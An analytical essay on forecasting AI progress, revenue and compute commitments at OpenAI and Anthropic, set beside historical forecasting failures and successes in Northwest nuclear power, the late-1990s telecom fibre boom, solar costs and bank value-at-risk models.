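Before training GPT-4, OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models by the same method and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, c is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove, and a and b describe how the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. The small models used up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company's researchers made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without looking at partial results, and the final loss matched it closely.

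Using small training runs to predict the results of a large one saves a lot of money. If the main run costs $1 billion, a test at one ten-thousandth of the scale costs about $100,000, so a company can compare many designs before choosing one. Engineers can also look for a fault if the main run's loss drifts above the predicted curve. However, companies have little reason to publish failed predictions, so nobody outside them knows how often the method works.

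OpenAI was still using loss to guide its investment years later. Weights & Biases, which sells machine learning tools, says the team behind GPT-4.5 relied on loss more than on benchmarks. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it the company's primary measure of progress in pretraining. But a low loss does not guarantee a good product. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, which disappointed many users, has a similar loss to the much later GPT-5.5.

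### From loss to abilities

OpenAI tried to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's results from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing power. Most of the predictions were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But the method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally. A company cannot use it to predict when a completely new ability will appear, which may be what the company most wants to know before investing.

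Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines. A scaling law can predict the probability a model will assign to the right answer, but the score depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model assigns 20% to the right answer and 15% to the most likely wrong answer, while a larger model assigns them 30% and 35%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the small model does.

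OpenAI's recent results in mathematics were also a surprise, after its researchers had been giving their models open problems for more than a year. Pachocki expects more new abilities as loss falls, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. An investor can therefore be fairly confident that OpenAI's next model will be better without knowing what the company will be able to sell.

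### From abilities to revenue

Revenue also depends on how quickly customers adopt a model and what price they pay, and errors in these estimates multiply. Suppose a company forecasts revenue of $200 billion but could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 about the model's abilities, 2 about adoption and 1.5 about price. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is:

exp(√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 2.5

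That gives a range of about $80 billion to $490 billion. But the errors are probably linked, because a disappointing model attracts fewer customers and forces the company to cut prices. If all three errors go in the same direction, the factor is 4.5, and the range is $44 billion to $900 billion.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he thought there was about a 50% chance that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. He was less sure how long it would then take to bring in trillions of dollars. He said it might take one or two years, or perhaps as long as five.

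Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current pace scaled up to a full year, was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and its revenue was only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save it from bankruptcy. Fivefold growth instead of tenfold, or a one-year delay, would have the same result. He therefore planned to spend hundreds of billions and accept that Anthropic might not be able to serve all its customers.

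Patel objected that anyone who expected a country of geniuses so soon should spend far more. To him, such caution seemed to fit someone who thought AI was ten years from earning trillions. Amodei replied that the gain from spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion was too small to justify the risk of bankruptcy. His position is consistent, because a company can be confident about a technology and still go bankrupt if its timing is slightly wrong.

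### When growth arrives a year late

Amodei also gave a simplified model of the business, in which a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to research. The computing bill is therefore two-thirds of planned revenue.

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue expects revenue to triple every year, to $60 billion and then $180 billion. It signs a contract for $120 billion a year of computing power, starting in two years. If revenue stays flat for the first year and then triples, the company will have $60 billion in annual revenue when the first $120 billion is due. The $60 billion shortfall is three times its annual revenue when it signed.

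A year later, revenue reaches $180 billion and the company has $60 billion left after paying for computing power. It breaks even over the two years, so the forecast was nearly right and the investment may still have been sensible. But to survive the first year, the company has to borrow $60 billion just when its forecast has failed. It can use the idle chips for research, which may give it a better model but doesn't cover the shortfall.

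The danger depends on how fast the company expected to grow:

computing bill / revenue = (2/3) × g

Here g is the expected annual growth factor, so 3 means revenue triples, and growth arrives a year late. The companies with the most optimistic forecasts have the least room for error. A company that planned for 40% growth can still pay, because its bill is 93% of its revenue. The bill is twice revenue for a company that planned to triple, and nearly seven times revenue for one that planned to grow tenfold.

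### The forecasts behind the contracts

Anthropic soon committed to buying far more computing power. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $266 billion in mid-2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that by its stock market listing in November, purchase commitments and leases together totaled $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030.

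Anthropic had been buying too little computing power. Its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which Amodei said the company had not planned for. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic has to rent more at short notice, usually at a higher price. It told investors that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. About 80% of the $518 billion in commitments it had disclosed by September either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not it used the capacity.

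The forecast behind these contracts is that Anthropic will have revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, so it has to roughly double each year to meet the forecast. If the growth comes a year late, revenue in 2028 will be about $95 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

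Anthropic could probably survive that delay. One of the five deals, for chips owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, costs about $37 billion a year at full delivery, and either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Cancelling it would leave about $66 billion a year for the other four. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and raised more than $80 billion by selling shares in November. But it has other large contracts, and the $66 billion is an average of payments that rise as more chips arrive.

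Commentators disagree about how likely Anthropic is to meet its projections. Gary Marcus sees no chance of it, while Mowshowitz calls them modest in many ways and would bet on them at suitable odds. A columnist for Observer thinks the revenue figure is probably realistic but doubts the timing, because many large businesses still use AI only for basic tasks. Cheaper models from competitors could also take much of the work.

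In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Over those five years, it expected to take in $840 billion and to spend $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else. Investors and lenders would have to cover the $278 billion shortfall.

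A one-year delay in revenue growth would more than double the gap, to $592 billion, if OpenAI did not cut spending. It would earn $36 billion a year for two years and would not reach $350 billion until 2031, so its total revenue through 2030 would be $314 billion lower. In practice, it would spend less on serving customers and would try to renegotiate its contracts.

The plan is also changing quickly. OpenAI's planned spending on compute rose from the $600bn it gave investors in February to $856bn in July, an increase of more than 40% (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July presentation was related to a computing deal, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI sees burning through US$278 billion by 2030*. A company negotiating such a deal has reason to show strong growth.

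Outside analysts do not always test AI companies' assumptions about demand. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, added up Anthropic's deals and projected that its capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. It then estimated revenue by taking demand "as a given". The size of the deals cannot confirm future demand, because Anthropic signed them based on its own demand forecast.

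### How the revenue forecasts turned out

Most outside forecasts of AI revenue were too low until the summer of 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion, above the $90 billion that superforecasters had forecast for the end of the year. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Todd points out that the largest AI company in that scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

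Growth then became less even. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, slower than before but still extremely fast. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, so the company would have to grow by 40% in a month to meet its projection. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies, which had looked reasonable in the summer, now looks too high.

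Differences in accounting make these forecasts harder to score. In September many investors believed that OpenAI was earning $70 billion a year. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın gelir beklentisinde 20 milyar dolarlık düşüş* explains that $20 billion of this came from attempts to match Anthropic's accounting, which includes sales made through cloud partners. When the lower figure came out in October, the Nasdaq fell by 1.4%, though nothing about OpenAI's business had changed. The $20 billion difference is twice the amount by which actual revenue had exceeded the superforecasters' figure in July. Their forecast was still too low, because revenue reached the predicted level five months early and kept rising.

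### Forecasts and share prices

Share prices also reflect forecasts, though nobody can read a single date or probability from them. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%. Two weeks later, Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had planned to ask. The shares closed their first day of trading at a price that valued the company at $1.8 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue.

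METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on the same day, 5 November. Investors were more worried that the returns would not justify the spending and debt, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). METR's estimate and the investors' concern could both be right, since AI's owners can earn less than expected even if the technology improves quickly. Competition could pass most of the benefit to customers, or governments could slow the technology down.

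Some investors follow capability forecasts closely. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street's fascination with METR's time-horizon chart and suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. No evidence shows that the chart has that much influence. The article also notes that people study the chart to confirm what they already believe.

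Sarma and colleagues say that models of AI progress based on computing power increasingly shape investment, and they want independent experts to test these models as thoroughly as climate and economic models are tested. They also treat investment in AI as useful evidence for forecasters, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But forecasters risk counting the same evidence twice if they treat data centres as independent confirmation of a forecast that persuaded investors to build them.

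A scenario can also affect share prices. On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, which publishes an investment newsletter, released *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weaker sales by replacing more workers. American unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls by more than a third. Citrini called the piece a scenario, not a prediction.

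The next day the S&P 500 index fell by about 1%, and some of the companies in the scenario, including American Express and DoorDash, fell much further. Many commentators blamed Citrini, but President Trump had announced new tariffs over the weekend, which could explain much of the general fall. IBM fell 13% the same day, after Anthropic promoted its AI as a way to modernise old software, an important business for IBM. The larger falls among companies Citrini had named are better evidence that the scenario mattered.

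The falls in share prices do not show that investors thought the crisis likely. Suppose a payments company would lose half its value in the crisis. If the scenario raised investors' estimate of the crisis's probability by ten percentage points, for example from 5% to 15%, that would justify a 5% fall in the company's shares. Some investors may not have changed their estimate at all, and sold only because they expected others to sell.

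### Forecasting demand for electricity

The computing contracts also require a lot of electricity. In the February interview, Amodei estimated that the AI industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that this was roughly tripling each year. Doing the arithmetic in his head, he got about 100 gigawatts for 2028 and 300 for 2029. The 2029 figure is about 40% of peak US electricity demand in 2025. Shortages of turbines, transformers or permits could stop the trend long before it reached that level.

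Official projections of electricity demand also differ widely. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. By late 2025, American utilities expected peak demand to grow by 166 gigawatts in five years, more than six times the growth they had forecast three years earlier. The consultancy Grid Strategies thought utilities were overestimating data-centre demand by about 25 gigawatts.

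Forecasts of electricity demand from data centres can be too high partly because developers often apply to several utilities for the same project. If a developer plans one 500-megawatt data centre and asks four utilities for a connection, each may include the request in its forecast. The national total then includes 2,000 megawatts for that project, even though no utility has made an obvious mistake. Utilities can multiply each request by the chance that the developer will build there, but they often don't know where else the developer has applied.

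Utilities can better tell which requests for power are serious by charging for the power that customers reserve. In 2025, Ohio's regulator allowed the utility AEP Ohio to make large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the projects that disappeared may have been real and moved to cheaper states, so the fall does not show exactly how much of the requested power was duplicated.

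Utilities also have to plan over much longer periods than AI companies' contracts cover. A gas-fired power station can run for 30 years or more, but Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom last five years, and it will soon be possible to cancel its deal with SpaceX within months. If a utility builds for a data centre that closes early or never opens, its other customers may have to pay, as they did after some earlier building booms. If it builds too little, AI companies will have chips they cannot switch on. Anthropic lists delayed power connections among its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

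American regulators are now considering who should pay these costs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to use less power when demand peaks. It is still working out how to apply this promise to capacity it leases in existing data centres, so the promise does not yet protect other customers everywhere.

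### The companies' own milestones

AI companies also set dates for automating their own research. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully fledged automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had met the first goal. This is some evidence that its planning is realistic, but OpenAI was judging its own work, and "intern" is a loose standard. A goal is also different from a forecast, because a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff or impress investors.

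Pachocki wants companies to use loss to decide when to stop as well as when to invest. He proposes that AI developers agree on a limit, based partly on loss, and not exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss suits this purpose because developers can predict it before a training run. But developers use different data, so their losses are hard to compare, and a limit on loss would not cover gains from reinforcement learning.

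Anthropic's main forecast about automated research appears in its share prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company as telling investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds that the statement rests on internal estimates and expectations about future models, not current ones.

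The phrase "may imminently" is too vague to score as a forecast, and companies have a legal reason to mention every serious risk in a prospectus. But the warning became hard to dismiss as a formality a few days later, when Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read her colleagues' report on Anthropic and concluded that the company had probably already crossed the threshold.

The prospectus describes faster AI research as both a business plan and a danger. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Yet Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely build new generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight. The company is considering policy changes to keep people in charge, but it may have little time to make them, because its measurements of progress lag and it may recognise a sharp acceleration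 only after it has happened.

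## Past cases: growth forecasts for electricity, telecoms and solar power

AI companies are signing long contracts based on growth forecasts, as companies in other industries have done before. Utilities in the American Northwest did so to build nuclear plants in the 1970s, and telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre in the late 1990s. In both cases, demand grew far less than expected. Energy planners later underestimated the growth of solar power.

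### Five reactors in Washington state

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year for most of the three decades after the Second World War, doubling every ten years. Utilities in the Pacific Northwest expected the same growth in the 1970s. Dams supplied most of their power, but few good sites for new ones remained. In 1968 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dams' power, and its customers proposed 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and more hydropower by 1990. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, puts the estimated cost at $15 billion.

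Demand grew by only 4% a year in the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). Ten years of growth at that rate raises demand by 48%, while the 7% that planners had expected would nearly double it. The region therefore ended the decade needing about a quarter less electricity than they had forecast.

By the mid-1970s the planners had already lowered their forecast to about 5% a year. A committee of utilities produced it by adding up its members' forecasts. The SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988) explains that the committee checked the arithmetic but not the forecasts. Some utilities ignored the effect of price on demand. If a company was considering several sites for one factory, each local utility might include the factory in its forecast. Bonneville also wrote the forecasts for many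 small utilities, which passed them to the committee. The committee then reported the total back to Bonneville, so the agency could easily mistake its own assumptions for independent support.

The table shows the committee's successive forecasts for 1980–81, from figures published by the SEC, the American securities regulator.

| Forecast made in | Average megawatts | Excess over actual use |
|---|---|---|
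| 1974 | 18,257 | 23% |
| 1975 | 17,674 | 19% |
| 1976 | 17,399 | 17% |
| 1977 | 16,978 | 14% |
| 1978 | 16,611 | 12% |
| 1979 | 16,460 | 11% |
| 1980 | 16,293 | 10% |
| Actual use | 14,830 | |

All six revisions were downward. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, six cuts in a row would happen one time in 64, so by 1980 anyone with the whole series should have expected another cut. But the documents for each bond sale gave investors the latest forecast without the earlier ones or the record of overestimates.

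The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency formed by local utilities, had started five reactor projects based on these forecasts. In July 1976, 88 utilities signed contracts for the last two, plants 4 and 5, and promised to pay for them even if they never ran. Together the two plants would have produced about 1,700 megawatts on average, and the 1974 forecast overestimated demand by twice that amount.

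The agency's cost estimates were even further off than the demand forecasts. It first estimated that plants 4 and 5 would cost $2.25 billion, but by May 1981 the estimate was almost $12 billion. By then it had sold $2.25 billion of bonds, the full original estimate, and the plants were 16% and 11% complete. Nearly half of its new borrowing went to interest. It abandoned both plants in January 1982. In June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign the contracts, and two months later the agency defaulted on the $2.25 billion, the largest municipal bond default in American history up to that time. The ruling caused the default, but the agency had already abandoned the plants because it could not finance them and it was no longer clear that they were needed.

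The building programme also reduced the demand it was supposed to meet. Bonneville charged its customers for plants 1, 2 and 3, and the region's average retail price rose from 1.7 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour between 1979 and 1983. Economists often estimate the effect of such a rise with the formula:

new demand / old demand = (new price / old price)^ε

Here ε, the price elasticity, measures how strongly people respond to price. With an illustrative value of −0.3, meaning that a 10% price rise cuts use by about 3%, the increase would cut demand by 17%, more than plants 4 and 5 would have produced. This is an example of reflexivity, in which a forecast affects what it forecasts because people act on it. But these price rises cannot explain the whole error, because use in 1978–79 was already 11% below the 1974 forecast.

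The utilities had warning before they signed. *Energy 1990*, a January 1976 study for the city of Seattle, found that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive, and that saving energy could replace new plants. Seattle's council voted in July not to take its planned 10% share of plants 4 and 5. The same month, a consultant reported to Bonneville that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as generating it with new reactors. Bonneville withheld the report until October, after the other utilities had signed, and then attacked it.

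Bonneville also made the most alarming predictions of shortage. In June 1976 it formally notified its customers that it might not be able to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. The GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, later found that Bonneville had contributed to the regional forecast, defended it and supported its customers' participation in the two plants. Utility managers who feared blackouts had an understandable reason to sign, but they were relying on advice from Bonneville, which had a stake in their decision.

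The agency's managers also had warnings about cost. In 1980 they adopted a budget that had a 20% chance of being enough, according to their own risk analysis. They did not tell investors this when they sold bonds for plants 4 and 5 that July. In November they rejected a staff estimate that the five reactors would cost $4.4 billion more than budgeted, and did not publish it. The two main rating agencies, which did not know about that estimate, kept their high ratings on the bonds throughout the four years of sales.

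Only plant 2 ever produced power. Decades later, Bonneville's customers were still paying for plants 1 and 3. They paid $87 million in 2020, and the debt will last until 2044.

### The internet and the 100-day doubling

In 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Several pages later, the department attributed the figure to an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. UUNET belonged to the telecoms company WorldCom, which stood to gain if customers and investors believed demand was growing rapidly.

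UUNET claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6-fold a year. Traffic did grow nearly that fast for a short time. *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimates that traffic on the main American networks rose from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, or a doubling every 112 days. Growth then slowed to roughly a doubling every year. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, traffic grew about 16-fold, compared with the roughly 25,000-fold growth that UUNET's rate would have produced.

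Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, also used simple arithmetic to reject the claim. He wrote in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Each of the world's 500 million users would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive no more than 28,000 bits a second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

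Telecoms companies also wrongly applied the internet's supposed growth rate to their whole networks. At the end of 1997, the internet used only about a tenth of the capacity of American long-distance networks. The table uses shares and growth rates from Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* to calculate total demand four years later.

| Type of traffic | Share at end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Demand at end of 2001 (1997 total = 1) |
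|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.60 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% | 1.73 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.99 |

Demand therefore rose about fourfold. Over the same four years, companies increased the length of fibre in their long-distance networks fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity rose 500-fold. Much of that capacity was never available to customers, because companies did not connect most of the fibre to working equipment. In June 2001 the Deseret News reported that companies worldwide had spent $35 billion on laying fibre in two years, and that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active.

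Executives used the claim about traffic to justify this construction. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that American fibre supply could not meet demand over the next few years. A witness told the House Financial Services Committee in March 2002 that telecoms companies had raised over $2 trillion from banks and bondholders since 1996.

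Telecoms bankruptcies followed, and the Los Angeles Times (2002) listed Global Crossing, with assets of $22.4 billion, as the largest up to January 2002. WorldCom collapsed in July 2002 after an accounting fraud. The congressional witness blamed the crisis more on manipulation of the capital markets than on exuberance. Both probably contributed, since a false growth rate made weak business plans easier to sell.

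Correct figures had been available since October 1998, when Coffman and Odlyzko published *The size and growth rate of the Internet*. They pointed out that a WorldCom executive had said the company's internet revenue was doubling each year while the capacity of its internet links was growing tenfold. The two figures were hard to reconcile, since WorldCom's internet subsidiary, UUNET, had not recently cut its prices.

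Many experienced engineers also knew that the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time and posted the results to their mailing list as *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Those who had worked on large networks since the early 1990s were sure by the end of the decade that traffic was not doubling every 100 days, but they kept quiet in public, partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the claim helped them get bigger budgets. At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division was still telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, although AT&T's researchers had published the correct rate two years earlier.

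Global Crossing's failure is more surprising, because its original plan used the right growth rate. In a 2023 mailing-list discussion, Täht's *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko recalled learning this as a consultant in lawsuits after the crash. Global Crossing correctly expected demand for its transatlantic cable to double each year. It also expected competitors to have trouble getting fibre, ships and permits. But they got all three, and many of them were building for a tenfold increase every year, so Global Crossing's accurate demand forecast did not protect it.

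The surplus was worth very little to the companies that had built it. Tyco International's *Tyco To Sell Its Tyco Global Network To India's VSNL* (2004) announced the sale of the company's undersea network for $130 million. A director on the buyer's side told Business Standard that the network had assets of almost $2.5 billion, so the buyer paid about five cents on the dollar. Odlyzko's impression is that companies never used much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre soon came on the market. The empty pipes beside it were more useful. Companies had often laid four at a time and filled only one, so they could later push new fibre through the others without digging again.

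Much of the predicted demand eventually arrived. The Dallas Fed (2002) recalled investors' hopes for television over the internet and music downloads, both of which became large businesses. If the three types of traffic had kept growing at the rates in the table, demand would have grown 500-fold and caught up with 2001 capacity by about 2010, which was too late for companies with interest to pay in 2002.

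Smith (2025), writing in Fortune, compares spending on AI with the dot-com bubble, and Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?* compares AI data centres with the surplus fibre. But AI companies report rapidly growing revenue, whereas the telecoms companies relied on a traffic figure that outsiders could not check. That revenue could still come too late to pay for the contracts.

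### Solar power and the cost curve

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the opposite error and underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the IEA projected about 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that total in 2016 and had more than 1,800 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew by more than 40% a year between 2009 and 2016.

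The IEA underestimated solar power for years. It raised its projections as new panels went up, but its main scenarios usually showed yearly installations levelling off soon afterwards. The IEA says that its scenarios are not forecasts, because they show what would happen under stated policies. Governments often strengthened their support for solar power later, which may excuse an individual miss but is a weaker excuse for a long series of misses in the same direction. A ministry with no other numbers was also likely to use the projections as forecasts anyway.

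Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) found in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most other energy models had underestimated the growth of renewable energy and overestimated its cost. They collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that reduces the cost by about 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

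A simple extrapolation of past prices would have done much better. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's price as a random walk with drift:

ln(next year's price) = ln(this year's price) + μ + random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the price is falling. To forecast, they add μ once for each year ahead. In the simplest version, with independent shocks, the variance of the error after τ years is:

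σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ. The term τ reflects the new shocks that will accumulate, and τ²/m reflects the possibility that the forecaster has misjudged the trend. Uncertainty about the trend becomes the larger of the two when the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back.

Suppose a price has fallen by 10% a year on average for 30 years, with shocks of about 15%. The central forecast for ten years from now is 35% of today's price, and the 80% interval runs from 17% to 70%. The wide range is a strength of the method. Farmer and Lafond used data from 53 technologies to test a version that allows for correlated shocks. They made forecasts from past dates with only the data available then, and found that the errors spread out roughly as the theory predicted. The uncertainty of most trend lines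 has not been checked in this way.

An experience curve, also known as Wright's law, links cost to cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) estimates that the cost of solar modules falls by about 23% each time cumulative production doubles. Projecting future costs from the curve requires an assumption about how fast production will grow.

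The experience curve also helps to explain how an error in forecasting growth can lead to an error in forecasting cost. If solar capacity had grown by 12% a year from 2009 to 2016, as the IEA's projection implied, the curve would have given a 26% fall in module costs. With the actual growth, it gives a 62% fall. Module prices fell by roughly 80%. A planner who underestimates how many panels will be installed will therefore overestimate their cost, and the high cost will then seem to justify the low forecast for installations.

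Projections that underestimated how fast solar costs would fall could lead planners to choose more expensive sources of electricity. If solar power cost $100 a unit in 2010, a planner using the average projected rate of decline would expect it to cost $77 in 2020. At the actual rate, it would cost $20. Any alternative costing between $20 and $77 would look cheaper than solar but turn out to be more expensive, and a gas or coal plant chosen on that basis might run for decades. The resulting losses are harder to add up. Way and colleagues estimate that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping a fossil-fuel system, even without counting climate damage, but that estimate covers future savings, not what planners have already lost.

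Some countries also gained by waiting, because others bought the expensive early panels and so brought the price down for everyone. But if every government had believed the low projections and waited, the price would have fallen much more slowly.

Cost curves have limits too. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts who predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years risk ridicule, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that much. But he warned that material shortages could stop the decline, and solar prices rose in early 2021. Forecasters must also decide whether a technology's cost will follow such a curve. In the 1960s Bonneville's administrator expected larger nuclear plants to bring economies of scale, but the cost of the Washington reactors later more than tripled.

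### Evidence, prices and ways out

Past measurements supported both the electricity forecast and the solar cost curve, but only the solar trend continued, so a long record is not enough to make a trend reliable. Unlike believers in the 100-day doubling, the utilities had a yearly comparison between their forecasts and actual use. By the late 1970s, that comparison was better evidence than the earlier decades of 7% growth, and it pointed clearly to lower demand.

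A trend line for demand also depends on prices. American electricity had been getting cheaper for decades before 1970, so the 7% trend described how demand grew while prices were falling. It was a poor guide to what customers would do when prices nearly doubled. With solar power, by contrast, lower prices attracted more buyers, and their purchases lowered prices further.

Telecoms companies also hoped that cheap capacity would create its own demand, but Odlyzko's data from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, suggest the effect was weak. In December 1998 SWITCH tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth. From 1996 to early 2001, traffic on the link grew by 88% a year and capacity by 165% a year. This is a direct test of the companies' belief, though it covers only one link, and its users were academics.

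The cost of an error depended heavily on whether the decision could be reversed. The Northwest's forecasters could lower their numbers every year, but the 88 utilities had signed contracts for plants that would take six to eight years to build, and they could get out of those contracts only by going to court. Seattle's council could still have looked for more power later, probably at a higher price, if demand had grown faster than *Energy 1990* predicted. Solar farms also allow later decisions, because a half-built one can already sell power, unlike a half-built reactor, and its owner can wait to decide whether to add more panels.

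## Past cases: models of financial risk, fish stocks, epidemics, weather and climate

The utilities and telecoms companies relied mostly on a single growth rate. Banks, fishery managers and health officials have relied on more complex models, and regulators wrote some of these into law or policy. Several failed badly, while weather and climate models have a much better record.

### Value-at-risk

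Value-at-risk estimates how much a bank could lose on its investments over a set period, leaving aside the very worst outcomes. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $23 million, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. In the simplest version, the bank assumes that daily changes in value follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculates:

value-at-risk = 2.33 × σ × √t × V

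Here σ is the standard deviation of the daily changes, t is the number of days, and V is the value of the investments. The worst 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, let them use their own models to decide how much capital they needed to absorb trading losses. Banks had to estimate potential losses over ten days, using at least one year of data. They then had to hold capital equal to the higher of the previous day's estimate and three times the average estimate over the last 60 business days. The Basel Committee (1996) expected this to require less capital than its standard method, and thought the saving would encourage banks to build good models.

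The weak point was estimating σ from a single year of data. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of investments and σ was 0.5% in a calm year. Its ten-day value-at-risk is about $37 million, so it holds $110 million of capital. If σ then rises to 2%, the bank has a 1% chance of losing more than $147 million in ten days, which would use up all that capital. The formula also doesn't measure how large the losses in the worst 1% of cases could be. In August 2007 Goldman Sachs's finance chief said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. If daily moves followed a bell curve, even a fall of eight standard deviations would happen only about once in six trillion years of trading, so the bank's model must have been wrong.

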